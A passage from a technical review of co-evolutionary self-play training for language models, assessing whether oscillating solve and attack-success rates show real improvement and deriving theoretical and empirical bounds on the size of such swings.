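Testing against opponents from outside the run is a less demanding alternative. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and modify programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each round produced a new program meant to beat all the earlier winners. The researchers then tested these programs against human-written ones that had played no part in training.

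Programs trained against a single opponent were specialists. As a group they beat or drew with 283 of the 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28 percent. Over many rounds against all the earlier winners, individual programs became more general, so absolute skill rose. But training against every past opponent is meant to prevent cycles, so this result does not show what happens when learners face only the latest one. Keeping all past opponents also makes the training target steadier over time, because one new opponent among twenty changes it much less than one among two.

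The main obstacle to cross-play is the number of language model calls it requires. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, argue for scoring every attacker against every guardrail during training, so that neither side specialises in a single rival. They point out that the number of tests is the product of the two population sizes, and that each test requires calls to a language model. FORK's matrix of 20 cells, with 65 harmful goals and five attempts at each, already requires 6,500 attempts. Raj and Deb expect that larger populations will need to test only a sample of opponents or use a cheaper model to predict the results.

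A sample should include some of the oldest opponents. Attacker 4 succeeds 70 percent of the time against the newest defender in both run A and run B, and its results differ only against the three older defenders. In run A it succeeds more than 90 percent of the time against all three, while in run B it succeeds 50 percent of the time or less against two of them.

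## Whether oscillating scores show that the learners are improving

Runs A and B had identical swinging score curves, though only run A's learners improved. Some researchers still treat swings as a good sign. The fullest case for that view is in *PopuLoRA*, published in May 2026, where Creus Castanyer and colleagues call an alternating solve rate "the signature of a genuine co-evolutionary arms race". The argument runs as follows:

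1. The students' solve rates rose and fell throughout training.
2. They did so because teachers learned to set harder problems, students caught up, and teachers then made the problems harder again.
3. This pressure gave the students abilities that they would not otherwise have developed.
4. A swinging curve is therefore a better sign than a smooth one that approaches a perfect score.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues write that the population's lower solve rate is a sign of strength and that a near-perfect rate is not the right signal. They do not state the last step as a general rule, but an engineer could easily infer it from their curves.

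### Eight adapters and one baseline

The teachers and students in PopuLoRA are adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The main run had four of each and lasted 200 update steps. Teachers write short Python puzzles of three kinds, in which the student must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program. Running the code shows whether an answer is correct, so no model has to judge it.

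A student attempts each problem eight times. It earns 1 for each correct answer, loses 0.5 for a wrong but well-formed answer, and loses 1 for an answer in the wrong format. The teacher earns a reward equal to the share of attempts that fail, unless they all fail. It loses 1 if the program does not run or does not always give the same result.

The baseline that set its own problems was a single adapter. Each adapter received the same amount of training in both arms, so the population used eight times as much in total. The four measures of program complexity (nesting depth, branching, lines of code and number of variables) fell during the baseline's run and rose during the population's. Creus Castanyer and colleagues divided the space of possible programs into 4,096 cells using the same four measures. The baseline soon stopped reaching new cells, while the population was still reaching them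 at step 200.

At step 100 the baseline set a problem whose program only multiplied a number by three. Comparing this with the population's example from that step is less fair than it looks, because the baseline's example was its most trivial valid problem, while the population's had median complexity. The population's examples from steps 5, 50 and 100 have nesting depths of 9, 9 and 8, so the evidence that its problems became more complex comes from the plotted averages, not the examples.

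On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the population averaged 27.0 percent and the baseline 17.3. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the scores were 69.8 and 59.4. But the paper's appendix gives the baseline an average of 65.5 on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Apart from rounding, all eight individual baseline scores in the main text are one standard deviation from the appendix's averages. This would happen if the appendix averaged two results and the main text quoted one of them. The other result would then be about 71.6 on MATH-500, slightly above the population's score, and about 15.7 on LiveCodeBench, far below it. The population's advantage therefore looks reliable on LiveCodeBench but not on MATH-500.

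### Stronger swings without higher averages

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained one teacher with one student, and eight teachers with eight students. If the swings measured useful pressure, runs with stronger swings should produce better students. The table gives the students' average scores in percent, with baseline figures from the appendix.

| Run | Swings in the solve rate | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Average of ten benchmarks |
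|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 14.3 | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| Single-adapter baseline | None; a plateau | 16.5 | 65.5 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | Weak | 17.3 | 73.8 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | Clear | 27.4 | 70.0 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (100 steps) | Strongest | 20.9 | 66.6 | 42.5 |

The lone student beat the baseline on most benchmarks and had almost the same overall average as the students in the group of four. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles is the main cause of the improvement. On LiveCodeBench, however, nearly all the improvement came with the larger populations. The run with the strongest swings had the lowest average of the three, but its students had only half as much training, so this is weak evidence against the argument.

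The teachers' scores suggest that a large part of the students' improvement did not require practice at solving hard problems. The four teachers earned no reward for solving problems, yet they averaged 44.9 percent on the ten benchmarks, close to the students' 45.5 percent. In the run with one pair, the teacher scored 44.9 percent and the student 45.4. Writing valid programs may teach much of what the benchmarks test, or teachers and students may both have learned something simpler, such as how to format an answer.

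### Other causes of a swinging solve rate

The teachers and students may well have overtaken each other, but several features of PopuLoRA could also make the solve rate swing.

Matchmaking is one reason scores can oscillate without any learning. The method estimates each adapter's strength with a rating system called TrueSkill and favours pairs that are predicted to be close. Suppose that two teachers and two students have stopped learning, and that each student solves 50 percent of its problems when the pairs are even. If they swap partners, the stronger student might solve 95 percent of the easier teacher's problems and the weaker student 25 percent of the harder teacher's, which raises the average from 50 to 60 percent. Chance results move the ratings, so the pairings can keep changing, and the average with them.

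Every ten steps, the method also replaces the lowest-rated teacher and student with altered copies or blends of higher-rated ones. In separate tests, these replacements took 10 to 20 steps to reach about their parents' level. If a new student's solve rate starts 20 points below that of the student it replaced, the average over four students falls by 5 points, and another student is replaced by the time the new one recovers.

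The teacher's reward could cause swings even if the students were frozen. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected reward for a problem is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8,$$

where the second term removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail. The reward peaks at about 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. Making problems harder than this soon becomes costly, and at $p = 0.05$ the reward is only 0.29. A teacher whose problems become too hard is therefore pushed back towards easier ones. With large enough updates, it could overshoot in both directions.

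The paper also plots which side is winning, and the lead alternates. In this plot, a student wins a match by doing better than expected, not by solving more than half of the problems. If the expectations are accurate, each side beats them about half the time, so the lead would alternate even if the solve rate stayed constant.

The solve rate for predicting outputs swings faster than the rates for the other two kinds of problem, which favours real competition as the explanation for the swings. New pairings and replacements affect all three kinds at the same time, so they do not readily explain why the periods differ. Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that the problems whose rates swing more slowly require a deeper understanding of the program.

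The run with one pair has only one possible pairing and no weaker members to replace, so neither procedure can explain its milder swings. The experiment introduced richer competition and those procedures together, so either could explain the stronger swings in larger populations. If four pairs swung independently, averaging them would roughly halve the swings. Stronger swings in the average therefore suggest that something moved the pairs together, which could be common opponents or the replacements every ten steps.

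The paper does not report the amplitude or period of the swings, or how many times the researchers repeated each run. Without the amplitude, readers cannot compare the swings with the variation that random sampling alone would cause. The paper compares every student with every teacher at five points in training, but only pairs opponents from the same point. A cross-play matrix would need to pair teachers and students from different points.

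*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of scores that swing with the training schedule. Yu and colleagues alternated between training a problem-setter for 5 steps and a solver for 10. The solver's reward dropped sharply whenever it received new questions, at steps 11, 21, 31 and so on. Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to harder questions, but a solver that had adapted to the particular questions in the previous batch might also do worse on new ones of equal difficulty.

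To help identify why the solve rate swings, researchers could run PopuLoRA with members paired at random, with replacements turned off, or with the students frozen while the teachers keep learning. If the solve rate kept swinging with the students frozen, those swings could not be caused by students catching up.

### A dip that did accompany better learning

A falling training score can be a good sign. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write questions that require a search engine, as the proposer, and to answer them, as the solver. The proposer starts from a known answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question. The question counts only if the solver answers it correctly from the documents the proposer found, mixed with a few irrelevant ones. The solver then tries again using its own searches, and the proposer's reward is the share of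 those attempts that fail.

The solver's reward rose at first and later dipped slightly, while its scores on two held-out question sets did not fall. Lu and colleagues take the dip as evidence that the proposer had learned to write harder questions. This is plausible, because the held-out scores make it unlikely that the solver got worse, and the document check removes many broken questions.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one of the roles frozen:

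| Who learns | Average on seven held-out tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (original model) | 41.5 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Both | 49.5 |

With a frozen proposer, the solver's reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there. Its scores on the two held-out sets rose and then fell, so the solver was overfitting even though its reward curve was smooth and high. This is good evidence that a rising training score can mislead, but not that oscillation shows improvement, because the successful run had one shallow dip rather than repeated swings.

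Without the document check, training barely improved the model. It averaged 49.5 percent on simpler questions and 36.7 percent on those that combine several facts, compared with 48.2 and 36.5 percent for the original model.

### Progress with a flat score

Other methods reward the problem-setter for aiming at a particular solve rate, which tends to flatten the curve by design. In R-Zero, a method that several later studies use as a baseline, the solver answers each question several times. If $s$ is the share of answers in the largest group that agree, the setter earns

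$$\min(s, 1-s),$$

minus a penalty for repeating itself within a batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. R-Zero has no answer key, so the solver trains on its own majority answer.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) kept this reward but added a penalty for questions resembling those from earlier iterations. They saved 200 questions from each of five iterations, had GPT-4o answer them, and tested every solver on every set. On each new set, the solver that the setter had trained against scored 47.5, 50.5, 49.5, 48.0 and 47.0 percent. These scores barely changed, but between the untrained model and the last solver, accuracy rose from 47.5 to 60.5 percent on the first iteration's questions and from 39.0 to 50.5 percent on the last iteration's. Both sides had improved, since later solvers did better on old questions and most solvers found later questions harder.

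Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, also report a long period of improvement without describing alternating phases. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as a proposer, a solver and a judge that scores both questions and answers. Performance improved for more than 250 steps, compared with the 45 solver steps and 15 setter steps reported for R-Zero at the same batch size. The model's average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 59.9 percent.

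The judge rejects low-quality questions, and the pool of accepted questions grew steadily. When Chen and colleagues removed this filter, the average fell to 56.2 percent and most of the improvement disappeared. Without proposer training, the average was 57.9 percent, so more than half of the improvement remained. Without solver training, it was 57.8 percent, so the model became better at solving problems without being trained directly to solve them. PopuLoRA's teachers did the same, though here all the roles share the same weights.

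These runs show how little the shape of the training score reveals:

| Run | Score during training | Skill on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| PopuLoRA, four teachers and four students | Oscillated | Higher than the baseline's on average |
| PopuLoRA's single-adapter baseline | Rose to near-perfect and stayed there | Higher than the untrained model's |
| Search Self-play, both roles learning | Rose, then dipped slightly | Rose and held up |
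| Search Self-play, solver only | Rose to about 90 percent and stayed there | Rose, then fell |
| R-Diverse | Stayed near 50 percent | Rose over five iterations |

If the solve rate stays well below 100 percent, the solver is not simply practising problems it can always solve. A steady rate of 50 percent is as good evidence of this as a rate that swings between 30 and 70 percent. PopuLoRA treats the level of the solve rate and its swings as one piece of evidence, but the other studies support only the argument based on the level.

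### Old problems and broken problems

A solve rate below 100 percent is not enough to show improvement either, because the setter may keep the solver struggling with a narrow range of problems. Li and colleagues found this when they ran R-Zero for five iterations on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 percent, then fell back to 42.9. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to one of the three most similar earlier questions rose from 71 to 84 percent. With the penalty for resembling old questions, and other changes, that share fell from 59 to 53 percent and the benchmark average reached 52.6.

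Li and colleagues describe R-Zero as cycling through earlier types of question. That would resemble run B, but their measure cannot show whether the setter leaves a type and returns to it or never leaves it.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to stagnation. In its version of R-Zero, nearly all of the setter's loss of variety happened between the first and second iterations, after which most measures levelled off. Common measures of repeated wording and new questions barely changed, so they did not reveal the loss. At 4 billion parameters, this version kept more of its earlier improvement, and the final solver averaged 38.3 percent against 30.1 percent for the untrained model. This suggests that early stagnation does not always lead to collapse, although the two studies used different tests and Dineen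 and colleagues trained the solver on the setter's stated answers instead of majority votes.

The proposed remedy, vocabulary dropout, bars the setter from using a random 15 or 25 percent of its possible tokens (words and parts of words) in each batch, except those needed for formatting, so it cannot keep reusing the same phrases. Over three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the 25 percent setting raised the solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8 percent. At 4 billion parameters, the 15 percent setting raised the average by one point and the 25 percent setting lowered it by 1.8 points.

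Questions with wrong reference answers can also lower the solve rate. In the standard 8-billion-parameter run, the setter gave the right answer to 81 percent of its questions in the first iteration but only 38 percent in the fifth. In one question, John had 50 dollars and bought a 10-dollar ice cream, and the solver had to work out how much he had left. The setter's answer was 50. The solver answered 40 in all ten attempts and the scoring marked them all wrong, so on a training curve such a question looks very hard.

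PopuLoRA avoids this error by running the code. But problems can also become harder just by getting longer. Yu and colleagues had the same untrained model attempt questions from different stages of an R-Zero run. It made more mistakes on the later questions, but these were also much longer, and Yu and colleagues attribute most of the added difficulty to length rather than deeper reasoning. The growing programs in PopuLoRA need a similar check, because more lines and variables can make a program tedious to trace without requiring any new skill.

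### What would support the argument

Showing that the learners are improving would take evidence from the solve rate, the variety of problems and the held-out scores together. The swings should exceed sampling noise, recur in repeated runs and persist without matchmaking or replacements. Each fall in the solve rate should coincide with new, valid problems that a fixed solver also finds harder. Held-out scores should also rise from one cycle to the next. If the same types of problem kept returning while held-out scores stayed level, the swings would instead suggest a run like run B. PopuLoRA reports growing variety and better final scores on average, which meets part of this standard, but it compares the main results only at the end of training.

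Training a new student on the teachers' problems would help check the quality of those problems. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from several 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on questions produced with vocabulary dropout averaged 41.3 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the model trained on questions from the standard run. The same test on problems from the start and end of successive PopuLoRA cycles would show whether the teachers' problems were becoming more useful or only harder for their current students.

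Even this pattern would not show that the swings caused the improvement. To test this, researchers would need to reduce the swings while keeping the models, the amount of training and the quality of the problems as similar as possible. They could, for example, give each student a mix of problems from current and earlier teachers. If held-out scores improved just as much with smaller swings, the swings would be a by-product of the competition, and engineers would have no reason to preserve them.

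## How to bound the size of the swings

If scores swing widely, the model that an engineer saves may be much worse than the versions just before or after it. An upper limit on the swings limits how much worse the saved model can be. The engineer can derive this limit theoretically from the game and the training settings, or get one from repeated measurements when nobody knows the game's details.

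A limit can apply to the parameters, the behaviour, the score or the duality gap, but limiting one need not limit the others. The small network with weights (2, 2) behaved exactly like the one with weights (−2, −2), though their parameters were far apart. In the six-round example, the attack success rate was 50 percent at the end of four rounds, while the duality gap was 0.3.

A useful limit on a win rate must also be tighter than 100 points, since the rate can never swing by more than that.

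### Noise around a stable equilibrium

In the damped game, gradient noise keeps the learners some distance from the stable equilibrium, and the step size affects how far. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the gradient errors, added over both learners. A simultaneous step of size $h$ then moves the pair by a random amount of typical size $hs$, on top of the usual spiral. If $D_t$ is the average squared distance from the equilibrium at step $t$, the next one is

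$$D_{t+1} = \left[(1-h\mu)^2+h^2\right]D_t + h^2s^2.$$

Setting $D_{t+1}=D_t$ gives the level at which the inward pull balances the noise:

$$D = \frac{hs^2}{2\mu-h(1+\mu^2)}.$$

Call the square root of $D$ the typical distance. The score's distance from its equilibrium value is at most 0.5025 times the squared distance when $\mu=0.1$, and the duality gap is 5.05 times the squared distance. With $s=1$, two step sizes compare as follows:

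| Step size | Typical distance | Average deviation of the score, at most | Average duality gap | Share of time at a distance above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 1.69 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.27 | about 6 in a billion |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in both directions. The squared distance then exceeds $r^2$ a fraction $e^{-r^2/D}$ of the time, so a moderate reduction in step size can make large swings very rare.

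The denominator reaches zero at the stability limit, $h \approx 0.198$. At $h=0.19$ the equilibrium is still stable, but the typical distance from it is about 4.8, so stability does not guarantee small swings.

Larger batches also shrink the typical size of the swings, in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ independent samples per update. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) confirmed this in simulations of two players who sample each other's moves between updates. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) reports the same scaling, but finds that the theory fails when players update after a single observation.

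For any other stable fixed point, the same reasoning gives the size of the swings in every direction. Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011), in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, used the equation

$$C = MCM^\top + N.$$

Here $M$ is the matrix that one training step applies to a small displacement, $N$ is now the covariance of the random displacements, and $C$ is the resulting covariance of the learners' positions. The equation gives the actual size of small swings rather than an upper limit.

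Noise can also shift the average score. Sanders and colleagues found that in matching pennies, one player could earn a positive average payoff if the two learned with different settings. In the damped game, the average score is about $h(s_x^2-s_y^2)/4$ for small steps, where $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the two learners' shares of the noise. The first learner is trained to lower the score, so the learner with the noisier gradients loses on average.

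### Lyapunov functions and ultimate bounds

The calculation for the damped game extends to games that nobody can solve exactly. It needs a Lyapunov function $V$, a measure that falls along the path of training, as in the impossibility theorem. Here $V$ is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. With noise, $V$ cannot decrease at every step, so the requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] \le \rho V_t + c, \qquad 0\le\rho<1,$$

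where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the noise in the next step. Applying this repeatedly gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_t] \le \rho^tV_0 + \frac{c}{1-\rho}.$$

The term with the starting value $V_0$ shrinks to zero as training continues. The remaining term is an ultimate bound on the average of $V$, meaning a limit that holds after enough training wherever the learners started.

The squared distance $\|z-z^*\|^2$ from an equilibrium $z^*$ works as a Lyapunov function in strongly monotone games. These are games in which, for some $\mu>0$ and every pair of states,

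$$(\xi(z)-\xi(z'))\cdot(z-z') \ge \mu\|z-z'\|^2,$$

where $\xi$ is again the joint gradient. In other words, the inward pull grows at least in proportion to the distance. If $\xi$ also changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two states, expanding the square as before gives

$$D \le \frac{hs^2}{2\mu-hL^2} \quad\text{for } h<\frac{2\mu}{L^2}.$$

In the damped game $L^2=1+\mu^2$, and the bound is exact.

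Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, proved a related result for a broad family of learning rules with constant step sizes. In a strongly monotone game there is a radius $R$, proportional to $\sqrt h$ for a given game and noise level, such that the learners spend at least a share

$$1-\frac{R^2}{r^2}$$

of the time within any larger distance $r$ of the equilibrium. This requires an equilibrium away from the limits on the learners' choices. Their bound on the average time needed to get within $r$ contains a factor of $1/h$, so smaller steps tighten the eventual limit but may take longer to reach it.

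Such general bounds can be very loose. At $r=3R$, the guarantee allows the learners to be outside the region up to a ninth of the time. In the damped game with bell-curve errors, they are more than three typical distances away only about 0.01 percent of the time. Neither figure rules out an occasional very large swing, which is more likely to occur in a longer run.

The swings have a guaranteed limit only if the gradient errors are limited in size. If no error in the damped game is larger than 1 and the step size is 0.05, the learners eventually stay within about 13.4 of the equilibrium. The worst case occurs when every error pushes outwards, in step with the rotation. If the errors are independent, the typical distance is at most 0.58. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the guaranteed limit only to 10.5, and even tiny steps cannot bring it below 10, because smaller steps average out random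 errors but not systematic ones, such as those a biased judge might cause.

Without an inward pull, the swings have no size limit, as with the neutral orbits. Lotidis and colleagues also proved that in games like $xy$, noisy learners in continuous time take infinitely long on average to get closer to the equilibrium than they started. If the game restricts their choices, they drift towards the extremes.

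A neural network's parameters can usually change in some directions without affecting its behaviour. The inward pull is zero in those directions, so a network game is rarely strongly monotone in its parameters. Lotidis and colleagues expect the parameters to wander in those directions while being pulled towards equilibrium in the others, but they have not proved a precise version of this claim. A bound on behaviour could still hold even if the parameters wander.

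### Games that only pull inwards from far away

Vlatakis Gkaragkounis, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities*, use a weaker condition that covers some non-convex games. For some solution $z^*$ and every $z$,

$$\xi(z)\cdot(z-z^*) \ge \mu\|z-z^*\|^2-\lambda.$$

Within a distance of $\sqrt{\lambda/\mu}$ the right side is negative, so the learners may move outwards there. Further away, the gradients must pull them back. The same calculation now gives

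$$D \le \frac{2\lambda+hs^2}{2\mu-hL^2},$$

which approaches $\lambda/\mu$ as the steps shrink. This floor does not come from noise. The game may have several fixed points within that region, or a cycle, so no step size can guarantee that the learners end up close to one particular point.

Vlatakis Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for noisy gradient and extragradient updates. Under mild conditions on the noise, the distribution of the learners' positions also converges to a single limit, so the typical size of the swings in the long run does not depend on where the learners start.

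*Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal, 2026) shows that the part of the bound due to noise is smaller when learners go through a fixed data set in random order, using each item once per pass. When $\lambda=0$, the bound on the mean squared distance shrinks as $h^2$ instead of $h$, so a tenfold cut in step size tightens the limit on the typical distance about tenfold instead of threefold. Co-evolutionary training can only partly use this, because the opponent keeps producing new data and the models sample new answers each time.

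Shuffling does not remove the floor. Emmanouilidis and colleagues give $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=25$ for a game with sine-shaped bumps. Even with tiny steps, the bound above guarantees only that the typical distance is at most about 5. Their own theorem has a larger constant, which raises this limit to about 14.

*Computing Equilibria in Stochastic Nonconvex and Non-monotone Games via Gradient-Response Schemes* (2025) instead sets a constant step size based on the planned number of steps, $K$. In the games it covers, the expected squared distance from the set of solutions after $K$ steps is at most of order $\log K/K$. The step-size formula requires constants that describe the game and its noise, and these are unknown for language models.

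An engineer who doesn't know $\mu$ or $s$ can still use the bounds to predict how changing the step size affects the swings, and then check the prediction. If noise around a stable equilibrium causes the swings and the steps are well below the stability limit, halving the step size should reduce the typical distance from the equilibrium by about 30 percent.

### From distance to score

If the score cannot change too quickly, limiting the learners' distance from the equilibrium also limits how much the score can swing. Suppose that moving the learners by a distance $d$ changes the score by at most $Gd$, where $G$ is a Lipschitz constant. If the learners stay within $r$ of the equilibrium, the score stays within $Gr$ of its equilibrium value, so its peak-to-trough swing is at most $2Gr$.

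In the damped game with $\mu=0.1$, the smallest valid $G$ within a distance $r$ of the equilibrium is about $1.005r$. This bounds the score's deviation by $1.005r^2$, which is twice the true maximum because the score is flat at the equilibrium and steepens only gradually. Converting a distance in weights into a bound on the score is much harder for language models. A small change to some weights may alter the output greatly, while large changes to others do nothing, so a constant that covers every direction may be too large to be informative.

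Measuring behaviour directly avoids this problem. An attack's success depends on the transcript, which consists of the attack and the defender's answer. If two pairs of models produce nearly the same distribution of transcripts, their success rates must also be close. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of $K$ between the two distributions limits the difference in success rates to

$$\sqrt{K/2},$$

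provided that the same judge marks both. If every saved pair is within 0.02 of a common reference pair, all success rates lie within 10 points of the reference's, and no swing between saved pairs exceeds 20 points.

This bound has no unknown constant, but it quickly stops being useful as the divergence grows. At a divergence of 2 it allows a change of 100 points, and a 500-token answer reaches that total with an average of 0.004 per token. A penalty for moving away from a reference discourages large divergences but doesn't cap them, so the engineer still has to measure the divergence. PopuLoRA used no such penalty.

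The duality gap has to be converted separately. Vlatakis Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that in monotone games, the long-run average of a related measure is at most proportional to the step size. They write that this measure is never smaller than the duality gap, but in the damped game it equals $\mu\|z\|^2$, which is about 50 times smaller than the gap when $\mu=0.1$. When the step size is small, the average gap in that game is still nearly proportional to it, at about $25hs^2$. An engineer who used the smaller measure would greatly underestimate how much a player could gain by switching to a best response.

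### The square-root law

A limit cycle needs a different bound, because its size does not come from noise. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* gives the standard equations for a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. In terms of the distance $r$ from the fixed point, they reduce to

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \beta r-r^3,$$

where $\beta$ is the amount by which a setting exceeds its threshold, in suitable units. For positive $\beta$, the learners move outwards when $r$ is below $\sqrt\beta$ and inwards when it is above. The cycle therefore has radius $\sqrt\beta$, and quadrupling the excess doubles the swings.

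The weaker condition on the pull gives the same radius. Here $\xi(z)\cdot z=r^4-\beta r^2$, which is at least $\beta r^2-\beta^2$ because the difference is $(r^2-\beta)^2$. The condition therefore holds with $\mu=\beta$ and $\lambda=\beta^2$, and the limit $\sqrt{\lambda/\mu}$ equals $\sqrt\beta$. A Lyapunov function can thus bound the size of a limit cycle as well as the size of noisy fluctuations around a stable point.

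The law gives the shape of the relationship but leaves a constant that, in a real system, must be estimated from two measurements. Suppose a learner's distance from equilibrium swings by 10 units when the delay is 20 steps and by 20 units when it is 26. A line through the squared swings, 100 and 400, rises by 50 per step of delay and reaches zero at 18 steps. This predicts a threshold of 18 steps and a swing of about 14 units at a delay of 22, which a third run at that delay would test.

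Swings in the score may follow a different rule. In a zero-sum game with no limits on the choices, the score is flat at a fixed point, so it changes with the square of the distance from that point. Just past the threshold, the score's swings grow in proportion to the distance past the threshold, instead of the square root of that distance. When payoffs are not opposed, a learner's score can still depend strongly on what its opponent does, and the square-root law usually applies.

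Itkin integrated the delayed punishment equation numerically for delays up to four times the critical value, and the swings grew continuously from zero, as the theory predicts. At 1.5 times the critical delay, making the institution's response sharper enlarged the swings until they nearly reached the limits of the population share. Larger time steps also made the swings larger than in the continuous equation. The constant therefore depends on the system and its settings, and the law holds only near the threshold. It also does not bound the swings if the bifurcation is subcritical.

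### How much of a swing is sampling noise

Even if both learners stood still, a measured success rate would vary because each measurement uses a limited number of problems. This variation is the noise floor. For $n$ independent problems, the standard error of the average solve rate is at most

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

Each PopuLoRA batch has 72 problems, which gives a standard error of at most 5.9 percentage points. Among 200 independent measurements from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about 5.5 standard errors apart. Noise alone can therefore produce a peak-to-trough range of up to about 32 percentage points in a 200-step run.

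PopuLoRA divides each batch equally among its three kinds of problem, so different curves from the main run have different noise floors:

| Solve-rate curve | Problems per point | Standard error, at most | Typical range from noise alone, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student, one kind of problem | 24 | 0.102 | 0.56 |
| One student, all problems | 72 | 0.059 | 0.32 |
| Average of four students, one kind | 96 | 0.051 | 0.28 |
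| Average of four students, all problems | 288 | 0.029 | 0.16 |

These are worst cases for independent problems, reached when a student always solves half of them and never solves the rest. If a student instead had an independent 50 percent chance of solving each problem on each of the eight attempts, that student's range would be about 0.11. The noise is larger if the teacher writes near-copies of the same problem. If the 72 problems were 18 groups of four near-copies, the standard error could reach 0.118. Invalid problems also add noise because they reduce the number of problems that count.

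The engineer can measure the noise floor directly by freezing both learners at one checkpoint and repeating the measurement with fresh samples, including new problems if training generates them. Doing this at a few checkpoints would show whether the noise changes during training.

The next step is to subtract variances rather than ranges. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.08 for the observed scores and 0.059 for the frozen learners' scores. The learners' movement then accounts for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.08^2-0.059^2}$, or about 0.054. If that movement is a regular wave, its peak-to-trough swing is about 0.15, well below the range that noise alone could produce. Scores can therefore span 30 points on a plot when the real swing is only 15, and the plot alone would not show the difference.

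Training noise contributes to the 0.054 because errors in the gradients move the learners themselves. Testing saved checkpoints on thousands of problems would reduce the sampling noise but not this movement.

### Testing for a period

A periodogram splits a score curve into waves of different lengths and shows how much of the variance each accounts for. Some wave is always strongest, even in pure noise, so its peak is evidence of a real cycle only if it is higher than chance would produce.

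The comparison should not assume that successive scores are independent. A learner changes little from one step to the next, so a score that happens to be high tends to stay high for a while. A simple model of this is

$$u_{t+1}=\varphi u_t+\text{noise},$$

where $u_t$ is the score minus its average and $\varphi$ measures how much carries over. With $\varphi=0.9$, the slowest waves have 361 times the power of the fastest, although the curve has no period. A test designed for independent scores would often mistake this slow wandering for a cycle. Smoothing the curve before the test creates the same problem.

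A fairer test has four steps:

1. Remove any steady trend from the unsmoothed scores and fit the model above to the rest.
2. Divide the periodogram by the power that the model expects at each frequency, and record the highest ratio.
3. Simulate 999 curves of the same length from the model, and treat each in exactly the same way.
4. Count the simulated curves whose highest ratio is at least as high as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000.

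The result is the approximate probability of seeing a peak this high if there were no cycle. Using the highest ratio from each curve corrects for testing many frequencies, because testing 100 frequencies separately at the 5 percent level would give about five false alarms.

Itkin's classifier labelled a run as oscillating if one wave carried more than a quarter of the power and the swings were large enough. A run could also qualify on its amplitude or standard deviation alone, even without a regular period. This may help explain why some runs with unchanging policies received the label.

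A significant peak in the spectrum is evidence of rotation or of a regular outside influence, such as PopuLoRA's replacements every ten steps, but it does not establish a limit cycle. In Galla's rock-paper-scissors simulations, learners that forgot 1 percent of their accumulated payoffs at each update would have settled if they had seen each other's exact probabilities. When they saw only a few sampled moves, they kept oscillating and produced a clear peak.

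In a short run, failing to find a peak is weak evidence that the systems aren't rotating. In the damped game with steps of 0.05, the systems complete fewer than two laps in 200 steps, so a test could easily miss the rotation.

### A bound from repeated runs

Repeated training runs give a limit without any model of the game. Suppose that an engineer has completed $k$ runs and recorded the largest peak-to-trough swing in each. If the next run is exchangeable with them, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, each of the $k+1$ runs is equally likely to have the largest swing. The next run therefore exceeds the largest past swing with probability at most

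$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With 19 past runs, the chance that another run under the same conditions swings more widely than all of them is at most 5 percent. With three runs, the number in the 8-billion-parameter vocabulary-dropout experiment, that limit rises to 25 percent. With Itkin's 50 runs per condition, it is just under 2 percent. The same argument works for the duality gap or any other number the engineer can compute the same way for every run.

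The 5 percent is an average over all the ways the 20 runs could have gone. If the 19 actual runs happened to be unusually calm, the risk for the next one is higher. There is about a 14 percent chance that the true risk is above 10 percent. The engineer would need 59 runs to be 95 percent confident that the risk is no more than 5 percent. The bound also covers only one future run. With 19 past runs and five future ones, the probability that at least one future run exceeds the old maximum can be as high as 21 percent.

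The bound also does not limit how far the next run might exceed the largest past swing. If that swing was 18 points, the next could be 19 or 90.

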